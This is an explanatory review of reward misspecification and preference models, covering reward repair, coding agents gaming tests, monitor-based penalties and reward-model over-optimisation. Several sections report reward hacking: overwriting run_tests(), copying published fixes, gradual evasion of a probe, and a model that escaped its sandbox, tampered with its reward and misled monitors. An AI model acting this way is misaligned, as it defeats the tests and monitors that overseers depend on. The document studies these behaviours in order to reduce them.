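Raters give more useful feedback when they compare the agent with the reference policy than when they compare two of the agent's own attempts. If the agent blocks the on-ramp, its attempts may differ only in details, so a preference between them gives no information about the blocking. When the reference policy lets cars merge, the rater can see the blocking as a difference between the two drivers.

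Write g(A) for the total correction over an attempt A. "Agreed" pairs are those that the original written reward ranks as the rater does, and "disputed" pairs are the others. The researchers fit g by minimising this loss:

loss = preference loss + λ₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] over agreed pairs + λ₂ × average of g(preferred attempt)² over disputed pairs.

The preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry cross-entropy, and the other terms penalize any change g makes except to attempts that the written reward scores too highly. Both weights equal 10 divided by the number of agreed pairs, so they shrink as that number grows.

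Here is one comparison from the traffic task, with invented numbers. The agent's vehicles block the on-ramp in attempt A, while the reference policy lets cars merge in attempt B. The written reward gives A 12 points and B 10, but the rater prefers B because commutes are shorter. Under the written reward, the probability of that choice was only σ(10 − 12), or 0.12, so the preference loss is 2.13.

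Suppose g takes 5 points from A. The scores become 7 and 10, the predicted probability of the rater's choice rises to 0.95, and the preference loss falls to 0.05. Adding 5 points to B instead would make the scores 12 and 15 and give the same preference loss, so the comparison can't show which correction is right. The third term is zero if A loses 5 points and 25 times λ₂ if B gains 5 points. With λ₂ at 0.1, raising B adds 2.5 to the loss, so the fit favours lowering A.

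The choice between lowering A and raising B affects behaviour that nobody has compared yet. Suppose a third way of driving, C, lets cars merge smoothly and has even shorter commutes than B, and the written reward gives it 11 points. If g has lowered A to 7, C has the highest score and the next agent is likely to find it. If g has raised B to 15, the next agent will copy the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw the second outcome in the tomato task when they removed the extra terms. The agent overvalued the three tomatoes that the reference policy waters and did not explore the right-hand side of the grid.

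In an extreme theoretical case, an agent chooses once among n options, and the written reward's only error that matters is overrating one option, which it ranks top. PBRR finds the best option after a single comparison because it always includes the agent's choice in the pair. Comparing random pairs takes n/2 comparisons on average before the overrated option comes up.

The method can also stop too soon. A fourth way of driving, D, might be better than C but get only 8 points from the written reward. If the agent has settled on C, and the rater and the written reward both rank C above B, the comparison is an agreed pair. The loss then discourages further correction, and the agent never tries D. In a small example with the same structure, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show that PBRR ends up with a policy that is better than the reference policy but worse than the best one. The method is good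 at correcting rewards that are too high, but less good at finding those that are too low.

### PBRR against the alternatives

The researchers scaled their results so that the reference policy scores 0 on the true objective and an agent trained directly on the true objective scores 1. After two rounds, PBRR scored well above every alternative in the lockdown, insulin and tomato tasks. The two rounds took 722 comparisons for tomatoes, 3,042 for insulin and 12,482 for lockdowns. In the traffic task, it tied with learning a reward from scratch. By the end of the comparison budgets, it had matched or beaten every alternative and beaten the reference policy in all four tasks.

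The statistical tests provide weaker support for PBRR. Outside the traffic task, PBRR beat each alternative by a significant margin in at least one round, which is a fairly easy standard to meet when there are several rounds. After the first round, though, no alternative beat PBRR in any task.

#### Learning a reward from scratch

This alternative, which follows Christiano and colleagues, discards the written reward, trains five reward networks, and collects preferences for the comparisons on which the networks disagree. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues strengthened it by adding the reference policy's attempts to the candidates for comparison.

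It could eventually match PBRR in some cases, but it was unstable: its agents sometimes got worse after a new batch of comparisons and then recovered. The tomato task shows why. After about 1,800 comparisons, the networks had seen many pairs in which the preferred attempt visited more tomato squares, so they had learned to give points for every step onto a tomato square. The true reward gives points only for the first visit, when the agent waters the tomato. The agent therefore stayed on a single tomato square and collected the learned reward indefinitely, much as the CoastRunners boat circled in its lagoon.

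The networks learned that bad reward from comparisons that reflected the true objective, so replacing one misspecified reward had produced another. The swings also make it hard to decide when to stop, because a designer who can't measure the true objective can't tell a good round from a bad one.

The researchers tried several published techniques for learning from fewer comparisons, including rewarding the agent for visiting unfamiliar situations. PBRR still did better in the early rounds, except in the traffic task, where one of these variants matched it after a single batch. They suspect that broad exploration is not very useful when most behaviour is harmful. For example, most ways of dosing insulin make the patient ill, and seeing many of them does little to show what good treatment looks like.

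#### Residual reward models

A residual reward model is the method most similar to PBRR because it keeps the written reward and learns only the missing part, g. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a version from Cao and others (2025). It fits g with the ordinary preference loss and compares the current agent's attempts with one another, not with those of a reference policy.

The residual model did badly in the tomato task even with a large set of comparisons. The first agent heads for the sprinkler and passes a few tomatoes on the way. Raters prefer the attempts that water more of these tomatoes, so the learned correction g adds points around the same part of the grid. The next agent stays there too, and the top half of the grid never appears in a comparison. Cao's group had reported strong results with residual models on robotic manipulation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the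 written rewards in those tasks already led the robot to make partial progress, so some of its attempts were worth learning from. This is plausible, and it suggests that residual models work better when the written reward is mediocre than when it leads the agent somewhere useless.

PBRR differs from the residual model in both its comparisons and its loss, so the team tested each separately. Training the residual model with PBRR's loss did not make it as efficient as PBRR, except in the traffic task. Training PBRR with the ordinary loss made it less stable and lowered its scores in all four tasks. Dropping just one of the two extra terms in PBRR's loss hurt performance only in the lockdown and insulin tasks.

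A variant of PBRR replaced half of each batch with comparisons between the agent's own attempts. This worsened early results in the tomato and lockdown tasks and later results in the insulin task, but the variant eventually outperformed standard PBRR in the lockdown task. Comparisons with a weak reference policy probably become less informative as the agent surpasses it.

#### Staying close to the reference policy

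A designer can also keep the wrong reward and penalise the agent for moving away from the reference policy. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* presents a version of this idea and proves that optimising the penalised reward can raise the true reward without access to it. The version in these experiments needs no preference comparisons, and it measures distance by the situations the agent gets into, not just by its action probabilities.

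Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave the penalty a considerable advantage by choosing, for each task, the kind and strength that did best on the true objective, which a real designer could not measure. PBRR still outperformed it. A strong penalty ties the agent to a mediocre policy, while a weak one lets it go back to blocking the on-ramp. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, describe the same tension in existing defences between suppressing reward hacking and permitting real improvement. PBRR also outperformed variants that combined the penalty with a learned reward or updated the reference policy after each round.

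PBRR uses the reference policy only for comparison, so a weak one matters less. PBRR still matched or beat every alternative when the reference policy was replaced with a randomly initialised one. It also stayed ahead when the written reward was too low for good behaviour, which violates the assumption behind its loss. This already happens in the insulin task, where treatment that keeps the patient healthy costs more and receives a lower written reward.

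### Longer training on a repaired reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether a designer could reuse the repaired reward to train other agents. They held the corrections fixed and trained new agents from different random starts. In the traffic, insulin and lockdown tasks, the new agents came close to the best achievable performance.

The team then trained the agents for many more steps than they had used during the repair. Results held up in the traffic task and improved in the lockdown task, but eventually got worse in the insulin task. This decline is a milder form of what Ibarz and colleagues found with their fixed reward networks. With more training, the agents found behaviour that the comparisons used in the repair had not covered.

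The researchers suggest training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible, but it limits how hard anyone should optimise a repaired reward. No one can tell in advance from the comparisons whether a task will behave like the insulin task or the lockdown task.

### What the guarantee requires

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, PBRR's agent does at least as well as the reference policy by the true objective. They assume that the rater always prefers the attempt with less regret, meaning the one that loses less compared with the best possible choices. They also assume that the rater compares every attempt the agent could make with every attempt the reference policy could make, that the extra loss terms shrink to zero, and that the corrected reward fits all the labels.

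The agent is optimal for the corrected reward, so its attempts have zero regret under that reward, and no attempt by the reference policy can have less. The corrected reward ranks all these pairs as the true objective does, so no attempt by the reference policy has less regret under the true objective than any attempt by the agent.

The result applies only once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds. Until then, the labels cover the previous agent's behaviour, and the new agent may have found an exploit that no rater has seen.

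In all but very small tasks, comparing every possible attempt effectively requires unlimited data. The extra loss terms did fade in the experiments, but the labels did not meet the proof's conditions because they contained random errors and were based on total reward instead of regret. The guarantee is also only as useful as the reference policy, so it is of very little use when that policy is random.

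A separate theorem covers a variant of PBRR that sometimes explores more widely. If the value of an attempt is a weighted sum of known features, the variant's total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The team did not run this variant, because its exploration step is intractable when the reward is a neural network.

### Simulated raters and real ones

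A formula generated every preference label in the PBRR experiments. This simulated rater usually preferred the attempt with the higher true reward and erred at random, mostly when the two rewards were close. The simulation did not include consistent biases, overlooked harms or fatigue, so the results don't show how much of the benefit would remain with human raters.

Raters would also have to compare entire pandemic responses, or stretches of an insulin record 1,920 steps long, rather than two-second clips. At a minute per comparison, a round would take about six hours for traffic and more than 100 hours for lockdowns. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that collecting so many judgements from experts would be prohibitively expensive. The workload might be smaller than this, because the 6,241 lockdown comparisons involve only 158 distinct attempts, and an expert who could rank those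 would settle every comparison.

The averages come from only three random seeds per method, and results in this field vary a lot between runs. The researchers tuned both the correction networks and the from-scratch networks on comparisons that included attempts by an agent trained on the true reward. The test between them therefore seems fair, but a designer facing a real misspecified reward would have no such agent.

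## Do preference models reduce proxy gaming in language models and agents built on them?

Text summarisation was an early test of preference models with human raters rather than simulated ones. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) optimised summaries for a preference model and, separately, for an automatic score in common use at the time. People then judged the summaries.

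### A preference model against a word-overlap score

The automatic score, ROUGE, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary that a person wrote. It can rise without any gain in quality. If the reference reads "the dog bit the postman", then "the postman bit the dog" gets a perfect score on a version of ROUGE that counts single words, because it contains the same words.

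Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries. Contractors compared nearly 65,000 pairs of summaries, and the team trained preference models on their choices. The contractors agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time, so the contractors seem to have judged roughly what the researchers wanted. The preference models were also good at detecting errors about who did what to whom. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a reference summary, the larger model scored the original higher 97.2 per cent of the time.

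The team compared the two scores under optimisation using best-of-n sampling, which generates n summaries and keeps the one with the highest ROUGE or preference score. A larger n gives a higher score on average, but human ratings did not keep rising with it. Quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level with ROUGE than with any of the preference models, including an older one trained on about three-quarters as much data. Past that peak, increasing n raised the ROUGE score without improving the summaries, which is proxy gaming.

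ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with the raters on about 57 per cent of pairs from models trained only by imitation, but on pairs from models trained on human preferences, its agreement fell to about 50 per cent, no better than chance. The preference models still agreed with the raters on 62 per cent of those pairs.

The comparison is limited because best-of-n is a mild form of optimisation, and Stiennon and colleagues did not report a matching test of policies trained by reinforcement learning on each score. They do cite an earlier experiment by Böhm and others, in which people preferred summaries from a policy trained on a learned reward to those from a policy trained on ROUGE. The preference models were also worse than people at recognising when a shorter summary was better. When raters improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred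 the shorter version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the larger preference model did so only 62.6 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned policies accordingly wrote longer summaries, though people still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the Reddit authors' own about 65 per cent of the time after a correction for length.

So a preference model can be much harder to game than the proxy it replaces. The evidence is direct, but it comes from short texts and a very crude proxy. A summariser also has no access to the software that computes its score, whereas a coding agent often does.

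### What a passing test leaves out

Developers now train coding agents mostly on verifiable rewards, such as tests that the finished code must pass. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how agents game these rewards. The tasks come from real changes to software projects on GitHub. The agent receives the project as it stood before a change and a description of the problem, and earns its reward if the repaired project passes the tests.

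The team had already removed later changes from each project's history and blocked network access for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review of the agents' trajectories still found that they retrieved a ready-made solution in 4.32 per cent of attempts. Those attempts passed the tests 72.34 per cent of the time, compared with 59.99 per cent overall, so training on the test result would tend to make copying more common. Agents tampered with the system that runs the tests in 8.25 per cent of attempts, and only 41.47 per cent of these passed. Tampering may still have helped, because agents may resort to it mainly on tasks they can't solve.

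Suppose two attempts at a task both pass, but in one the agent found and fixed the faulty line, while in the other it copied the published fix from the internet. If the patches are identical, a preference model that reads only the patch has to give them the same score. Reading only the final report can be even worse, because if people prefer a tampering agent's claim of complete success to an honest agent's admission that one test still fails, the preference model adds to the reward for tampering.

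A preference model that reads the whole trajectory could tell these attempts apart if people had compared similar trajectories and marked down the copying or tampering. Adding its score to the test result could penalise an agent for editing tests, looking up the answer, or writing special cases for the test inputs. It could also give an agent credit for admitting failure, which a pass-or-fail reward never does.

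A preference model would have plenty of proxy gaming to catch. *Coding or Cheating?*, an investigation of coding agents from late 2026, found that nearly every model tested tried to game its reward despite a hardened environment, and that the attempts recurred across problems. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of open models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model in every pair gamed its task more often, with a relative increase of 32 to 170 per cent. Across the pairs, the average increase was 301 per cent in coding settings and 43 per cent elsewhere.

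All four later models had trained on verifiable rewards for mathematics and code. Some had also trained against reward models on a broader set of tasks, and the recipe for one pair included DPO. Gaming evidently rose despite some preference training. This is weak evidence about how well a targeted preference model would work, since Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did not isolate the effect of preference training, and there is no particular reason to expect a model trained on comparisons of chat responses to penalise test tampering.

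### Judges that read the whole trajectory

The Qwen Team tried a different kind of trajectory reader, a monitor that records the agent's commands, network access, edits and final patch and checks them against a list of suspicious patterns. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, the risk that the agent has obtained the answer, and what to do about it. The agent receives a penalty when its trajectory matches a pattern. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer examines new trajectories, especially those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and the team adds recurring tricks to the list.

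The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real software repairs.

| Outcome | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without triggering the monitor | 40.22% | 60.53% |

The last two rows sum to the ordinary pass rate, which was about 69 per cent without the monitor and 61 per cent with it. Someone choosing between the agents on test results alone would therefore have picked the one that gamed more.

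The change is very large, but the Qwen Team measured gaming with the same monitor it used in training. The monitor is a list of prohibitions with an AI reviewer, so an agent that found a trick missing from the list would count as clean. It also uses no human comparisons. The finding shows that a penalty based on the trajectory can change how an agent gets its results, but not whether a preference model would identify the same behaviour.

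The same team found that a judge can fail because it is given the wrong evidence. The team first scored web pages using AI judges that received screenshots, with or without the source code. The policy learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. The team then built a judge that operates the page in a browser, clicking buttons and filling in forms, and scores a recording of what happens. With this judge, code length remained stable and the policy did better on held-out tasks. These judges were AI models with rubrics, but a preference model that compares screenshots would have the same weakness.

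#### Replacing the rules for computer-use agents

A computer-use agent operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Its reward usually comes from a rule that inspects the program's internal state at the end of the task. These rules can reject correct work or become outdated when a website changes. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced these rules with a learned judge that scores the agent's whole trajectory.

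The judge first writes a short description of what the agent clicked at each step and how the screen changed. It then looks for evidence in this timeline and can inspect individual screenshots more closely. It gives the attempt seven scores, such as how far the task progressed and how reliable the evidence of success is, and assigns each step to one of nine classes. A formula combines the scores and classes into one reward.

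Wan and colleagues trained agents from two starting models on three groups of tasks, using either the judge or the rules. They then used the rules to measure every agent's success on separate test tasks. With one starting model, agents trained on the judge succeeded on 27.99 per cent of test tasks, compared with 22.91 per cent for agents trained on the rules. With the other, the figures were 31.63 and 30.15 per cent. The average gain from training on the judge was 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.15.

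On the training tasks, the order was reversed. For the second starting model, the rule-trained agents succeeded 56.15 per cent of the time and the judge-trained agents 48.91 per cent. The rule-trained agents may have learned quirks of the rules that did not carry over to new tasks. But each group had at most 24 training tasks, and ordinary overfitting to so few tasks would produce much the same results. Success rates alone therefore can't show whether the judge reduced gaming.

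The rules are an imperfect measure. In a separate check of about 1,000 trajectories, the team found 71 on which the rules and an AI judge gave different verdicts. People who re-examined them agreed with the judge more often than with the rules.

SeekJudge has a similar role to a preference model but is trained differently. People labelled only about 20 trajectories, which the team used to tune its instructions. Larger AI models then labelled some 10,000 more, and the final judge learned to imitate them. On a deliberately difficult benchmark, it scored 74.2 for its verdicts on whole trajectories, fairly close to a human expert's 82.2, on a measure that combines false alarms and misses. But it found only 33.1 per cent of the steps that people had marked as wrong. This weakness matters more for detecting gaming than for judging ordinary task success, because an agent may tamper with a test in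 a single step of a trajectory hundreds of steps long.

#### Feedback from users

The Qwen Team trained an agent directly on users' feedback instead of using the feedback to train a reward model. It argues that users' intentions are too varied for a fixed reward model to capture, and that a stronger policy will exploit whatever the model misses. An AI judge labelled replies from the company's software engineers in 125,528 trajectories as approval, rejection or neither. Of the replies after the opening request, 20.0 per cent were rejections and 3.5 per cent were approvals.

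The resulting agents improved on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one. These gains in task completion do not show whether gaming fell. The case against a reward model also rests on argument rather than experiment. Direct training has the same difficulty with hidden tampering, because a user who sees working code may approve it without knowing how the agent produced it.

### Penalties for tampering in a small model

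Two related papers report controlled experiments on what happens when a detector of gaming becomes part of the reward for Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The first, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (ICLR 2026), introduced a coding task in which the model can overwrite its tests and a medical conversation task that partly rewards sycophancy, or agreeing with the patient regardless of the facts. Its best interventions performed about as well as training without the loophole, with no significant increase in gaming.

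The methods included penalising detected gaming and using inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model to exploit the loophole during training and later remove that instruction. None was a preference model. According to the paper, imperfect detectors and differences between training runs make the results hard to rely on.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) extended this work in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They ran every experiment ten times and added a third task, writing biographies, in which the model can get more reward by inventing facts.

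In the medical task, the patient suggests a diagnosis that is right half the time. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer, or 0.5 for agreeing with the patient when the patient is wrong. A model that always agrees with the patient therefore averages 0.75. A model that ignores the patient's suggestion would have to be right about three-quarters of the time to do as well. The correct answer always earns more, but sycophancy is a safer strategy for a model with limited medical knowledge.

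In the coding task, code that compiles earns 0.5 points and code that passes the tests earns another 3. A function called run_tests() runs the checks, and the model can replace it with a function of the same name that accepts anything. Wong and colleagues tried to stop this by penalising responses that a monitor flagged. One monitor was a much larger language model that rated each response for gaming. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model being trained. The larger language model resembles a preference model because it is a network that scores behaviour and its score changes the reward, but it had not learned from human comparisons.

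Most runs still ended in gaming. The model's real coding ability improved slightly over training with the judge, though far less than in training without the loophole, and declined slightly with the probe.

#### When does tampering still pay?

A simple sum explains how a penalty is meant to work. Suppose a monitor is right 90 per cent of the time, a flag costs 3 points, and an honest attempt solves the problem 35 per cent of the time. The average rewards are

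tampering: 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Honest work earns a higher average reward than tampering, even though the monitor wrongly flags a tenth of it. But if the policy finds a form of tampering that the monitor catches less than 75 per cent of the time, the average reward for that tampering exceeds 1.25 and it becomes the better strategy again. Likewise, when a preference model is added to a test result, its average accuracy matters less than the score it gives the particular exploit that the policy has found.

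Wong and colleagues tested this with artificial monitors, which they made 90, 70 or 50 per cent accurate by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. The 90 and 70 per cent versions matched or beat the judge and the probe, even where those real monitors had been at least as accurate before training. A policy can't learn to exploit random errors, but it can learn to exploit the repeatable mistakes that the judge and the probe make. Preference models also make repeatable mistakes, so their accuracy on ordinary comparisons may greatly overstate the protection they give.

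Among gamed responses, the share with an explanation after the code rose from 5 per cent in unmonitored runs to 29 per cent in runs with the judge, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5 to 21 per cent. The judge did worse on responses with these features, but the correlations were very weak, around −0.03, so neither feature explains much of its failure. The tampered code was visible in these responses and was sufficient evidence of gaming, but the judge still missed many cases, so giving a judge more of the trajectory is not always enough.

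#### Better monitors

A probe trained on examples of this particular exploit did much better. The researchers trained it on gamed responses from three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the probe in place. The policy did not start gaming in any of the repeats. The probe also suppressed gaming in seven runs that used the training problems in a new order. In those seven runs, however, the policy's internal activity shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores, an early sign of evasion. Examples of the current exploit are more useful than general ones but become less useful as the policy changes, which fits the case for fresh comparisons.

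Easier problems also reduced gaming. In the calculation above, raising the rate of honest solutions from 35 to 60 per cent lifts the average reward for an honest attempt from 1.25 to 2.0, so a monitor can miss more tampering before tampering earns more on average than an honest attempt. When Wong and colleagues applied their findings to the medical and biography tasks, some designs brought gaming back to its level before training.

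*Countdown-Code* (2026) tests penalties in another small coding environment, where researchers could to some extent check directly whether the model was gaming. Every intervention held gaming below 20 per cent, and larger penalties worked better than smaller ones. Only the penalties and a filter that removed gamed examples before reinforcement learning preserved the model's performance on the real task. This is good evidence that penalties work when detection is reliable. A preference model would have to do the detecting itself, and the judge in Wong and colleagues' experiments shows how detection can go wrong.

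### Would a more capable agent stop gaming by itself?

A preference model might be unnecessary if larger models or better training methods removed proxy gaming. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested whether they do in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, using text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, the collection that includes the tomato-watering task. A language model receives the grid as characters and chooses a move at each step. They track both the reward the agent observes and a hidden score for what the designers wanted.

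They first tested existing models without further training. In the tomato task, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 points of observed reward but only 3.41 on the hidden score. In a boat race, it moved back and forth between two squares and never completed the course, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

The boat race is weaker evidence of proxy gaming than it looks. GPT-5-mini's loop earned 9.43 points of observed reward, while the laps earned 24.07, so the model was playing badly even by the faulty measure. The prompts also left out the purpose of each task. When Çağatan and Zhao told a related Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, more than half of the way to the 48.42 that the lap-completing model achieved. Instructions evidently matter a lot for this model, although Çağatan and Zhao conclude that unclear instructions are not the main cause.

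They then trained four Qwen models, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. The observed reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. Giving finer credit to individual actions, changing the prompts, showing the agent more of its history, and encouraging more varied actions did not fix this. The evidence is weaker for the largest model, which had fewer runs than the others. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to poor exploration. In their account, the models start with enough skill to find a locally rewarding strategy and settle on it before they discover the safe one.

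None of these changes involved a preference model. The agents kept optimising the wrong reward, which supports looking beyond size and small adjustments to training. The study also suggests that language-model agents might need a reference policy for comparison, as in Preference-Based Reward Repair, because raters have nothing better to prefer if every attempt uses the same bad strategy.

In a task that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking received a high hidden score because it walked straight onto the square that interrupts it. Its reasoning shows that it had mistaken the square for an object to collect. A rater who saw only the moves would prefer this behaviour without learning of the mistake.

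### Teaching good conduct alongside hackable tasks

Developers can use judgements of good conduct on other tasks and hope that the lessons carry over to coding, rather than have a preference model inspect every coding task. A late 2026 study, *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested a version of this idea with gpt-oss-20b, an open language model. The researchers first gave the model character training, which is meant to instil particular rules or values, and then trained it on coding tasks with exploitable rewards.

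The character training did not prevent gaming on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task and an agent can pass only by gaming them or writing special cases, or on School of Reward Hacks, a set of single-response tasks that gpt-oss-20b already gamed often. Character training gives general guidance and is not a preference model trained on comparisons involving tampering, so the result mainly suggests that good conduct learned elsewhere may not carry over to tasks that reward gaming.

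Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reported more encouraging results. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company describes training a large model on 80 real environments that its monitoring or quality reviews had identified as exploitable. It wanted to know how a model might turn out without its usual efforts to find and repair such environments.

The resulting model strongly pursued high scores. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox, the closed computer system meant to contain it, and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. In the cybersecurity simulations, it behaved worse than both the same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so no real system was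 at risk, but it is hard to know how closely this behaviour matches what the model would do in the real world.

Anthropic says that alignment training environments, tasks meant to teach good conduct, can "substantially reduce" both gaming and reward-seeking. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards, and it counts a reward model used in training as a grader. A reward-seeking agent could therefore target a preference model too. Anthropic's post gives no figures for the reduction and does not specify how the environments calculate rewards, so they may or may not use preference models. The finding supports adding training in good conduct, but it does not show which kind of reward caused the reduction.

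A later Anthropic assessment examined four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. On a separate evaluation, which did not measure proxy gaming, more alignment training environments reduced biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. The assessment also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the most serious incident, because the model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. A preference model that reads whole trajectories would read the same kind of persuasive but false account.

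In February 2026, during reinforcement learning for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff found that the model was gaming a reward for honesty by adding more and more disclaimers and caveats. It had also begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic does not say whether the honesty reward came from a preference model, a rubric or another judge. Any of them could be gamed this way, because honest answers often contain caveats, and a score that increases with caveats will keep rising after they stop adding information. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version of the model from before the habit formed, and changed the environments before continuing.

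## What happens when an agent is optimised too hard against a preference model?

In a typical run, the preference score and the true objective rise together at first. Then the true objective levels off and starts to fall while the preference score keeps rising. Training past that point is over-optimisation. A designer who watches only the preference score can't tell when this happens. Finding that point with human raters is expensive, because they have to judge new outputs at many stages of training and the differences between stages are often small.

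### A gold model in place of the raters

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this cost by replacing the raters with a neural network. It used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter preference model as a gold reward model, which stands in for the true objective in an experiment.

A policy wrote 100,000 pairs of responses, each pair to the same prompt, and the gold model labelled the response it scored higher as the preferred one. The researchers held back 10 per cent of these comparisons for testing and trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised policies with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters against the smaller models, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO. The gold model scored the results but was not used in the optimisation.

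Because preference scores have no natural zero, the team shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. They also scaled the gold scores so that a gain of 1 is one standard deviation.

One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A preference model with 12 million parameters chose from larger and larger sets of responses. From 10 responses it chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 it chose a sentence about a tornado, which it scored nearly four times as high as the sponge, and the gold score fell to −0.34. From 30,000 it chose a description of a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Results for single questions are erratic like this, and a clean trend appears only in averages over many questions.

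### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plot the average gold score R against d, the square root of the KL distance between the optimised policy and the starting one. For small changes, KL distance grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. They found that these formulas fit:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

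In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate at which the gold score rises. In both formulas, a larger β makes the curve bend down sooner. Both α and β depend on the preference model and the optimisation method. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. The best-of-n curve is αd − βd², with slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at

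d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β).

The score returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance to the peak. (The caption to one of the paper's charts gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βe^(α/β − 1).

Here the score returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times the distance to the peak.

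For best-of-n, the KL distance depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To see why, we can rank every response the policy could give by preference score, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). A random response is equally likely to land anywhere on that scale, while the best of n lands at position u with density n·u^(n−1). The KL distance is the average logarithm of that density, which equals the formula above if no two responses tie.

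Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25. These numbers are invented, but they show the shape of the curve.

| Responses sampled (n) | KL distance | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| about 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = 2, a KL distance of 4, and falls to zero at d = 4. Choosing the best of 16 responses already gives nine-tenths of the maximum gain. The decline after the peak is gradual, so with these numbers best-of-n would waste a great deal of computation long before it did serious harm.

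For reinforcement learning, with α at 1 and β at 0.5 (also invented values), the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7, a KL distance of 7.4, and falls to zero at a KL distance of about 55. In the experiments, too, reinforcement learning used far more KL distance than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL distance is a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised. When they compared the methods at equal preference scores, the curves looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

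The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of a new experiment up to n = 60,000 well. They chose the reinforcement-learning formula after other candidates fitted or extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the preference score, which is unfortunate because that is the score a designer can see.

They also tried adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning. The penalty made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, but didn't change its gold score at any given KL distance, so it did no more than stopping training early would have. They caution that this result could be sensitive to the training algorithm's settings.

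Several later experiments have found the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical rubrics was tested on questions unlike those in its training. Its gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240, then fell while the proxy score climbed to 72 per cent. In both counselling and creative writing, Baldo and colleagues saw quality fall as the preference score rose.

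An imperfect preference model doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every response correctly, so picking the top-scoring response from a larger and larger set does no harm on average. The paper also cites work by Khalaf and others on choosing among outputs without retraining the policy. In that setting, the true objective can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

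### What moves the peak

Gao and colleagues found that larger preference models allowed more optimisation and gave better results, using a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and 90,000 training comparisons. In reinforcement learning, α could stay the same across preference model sizes, while β fell smoothly as the models grew. Small changes in β matter a lot because it appears in an exponent. In the invented case above, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL distance of 7.4 to about 20 and raises the gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

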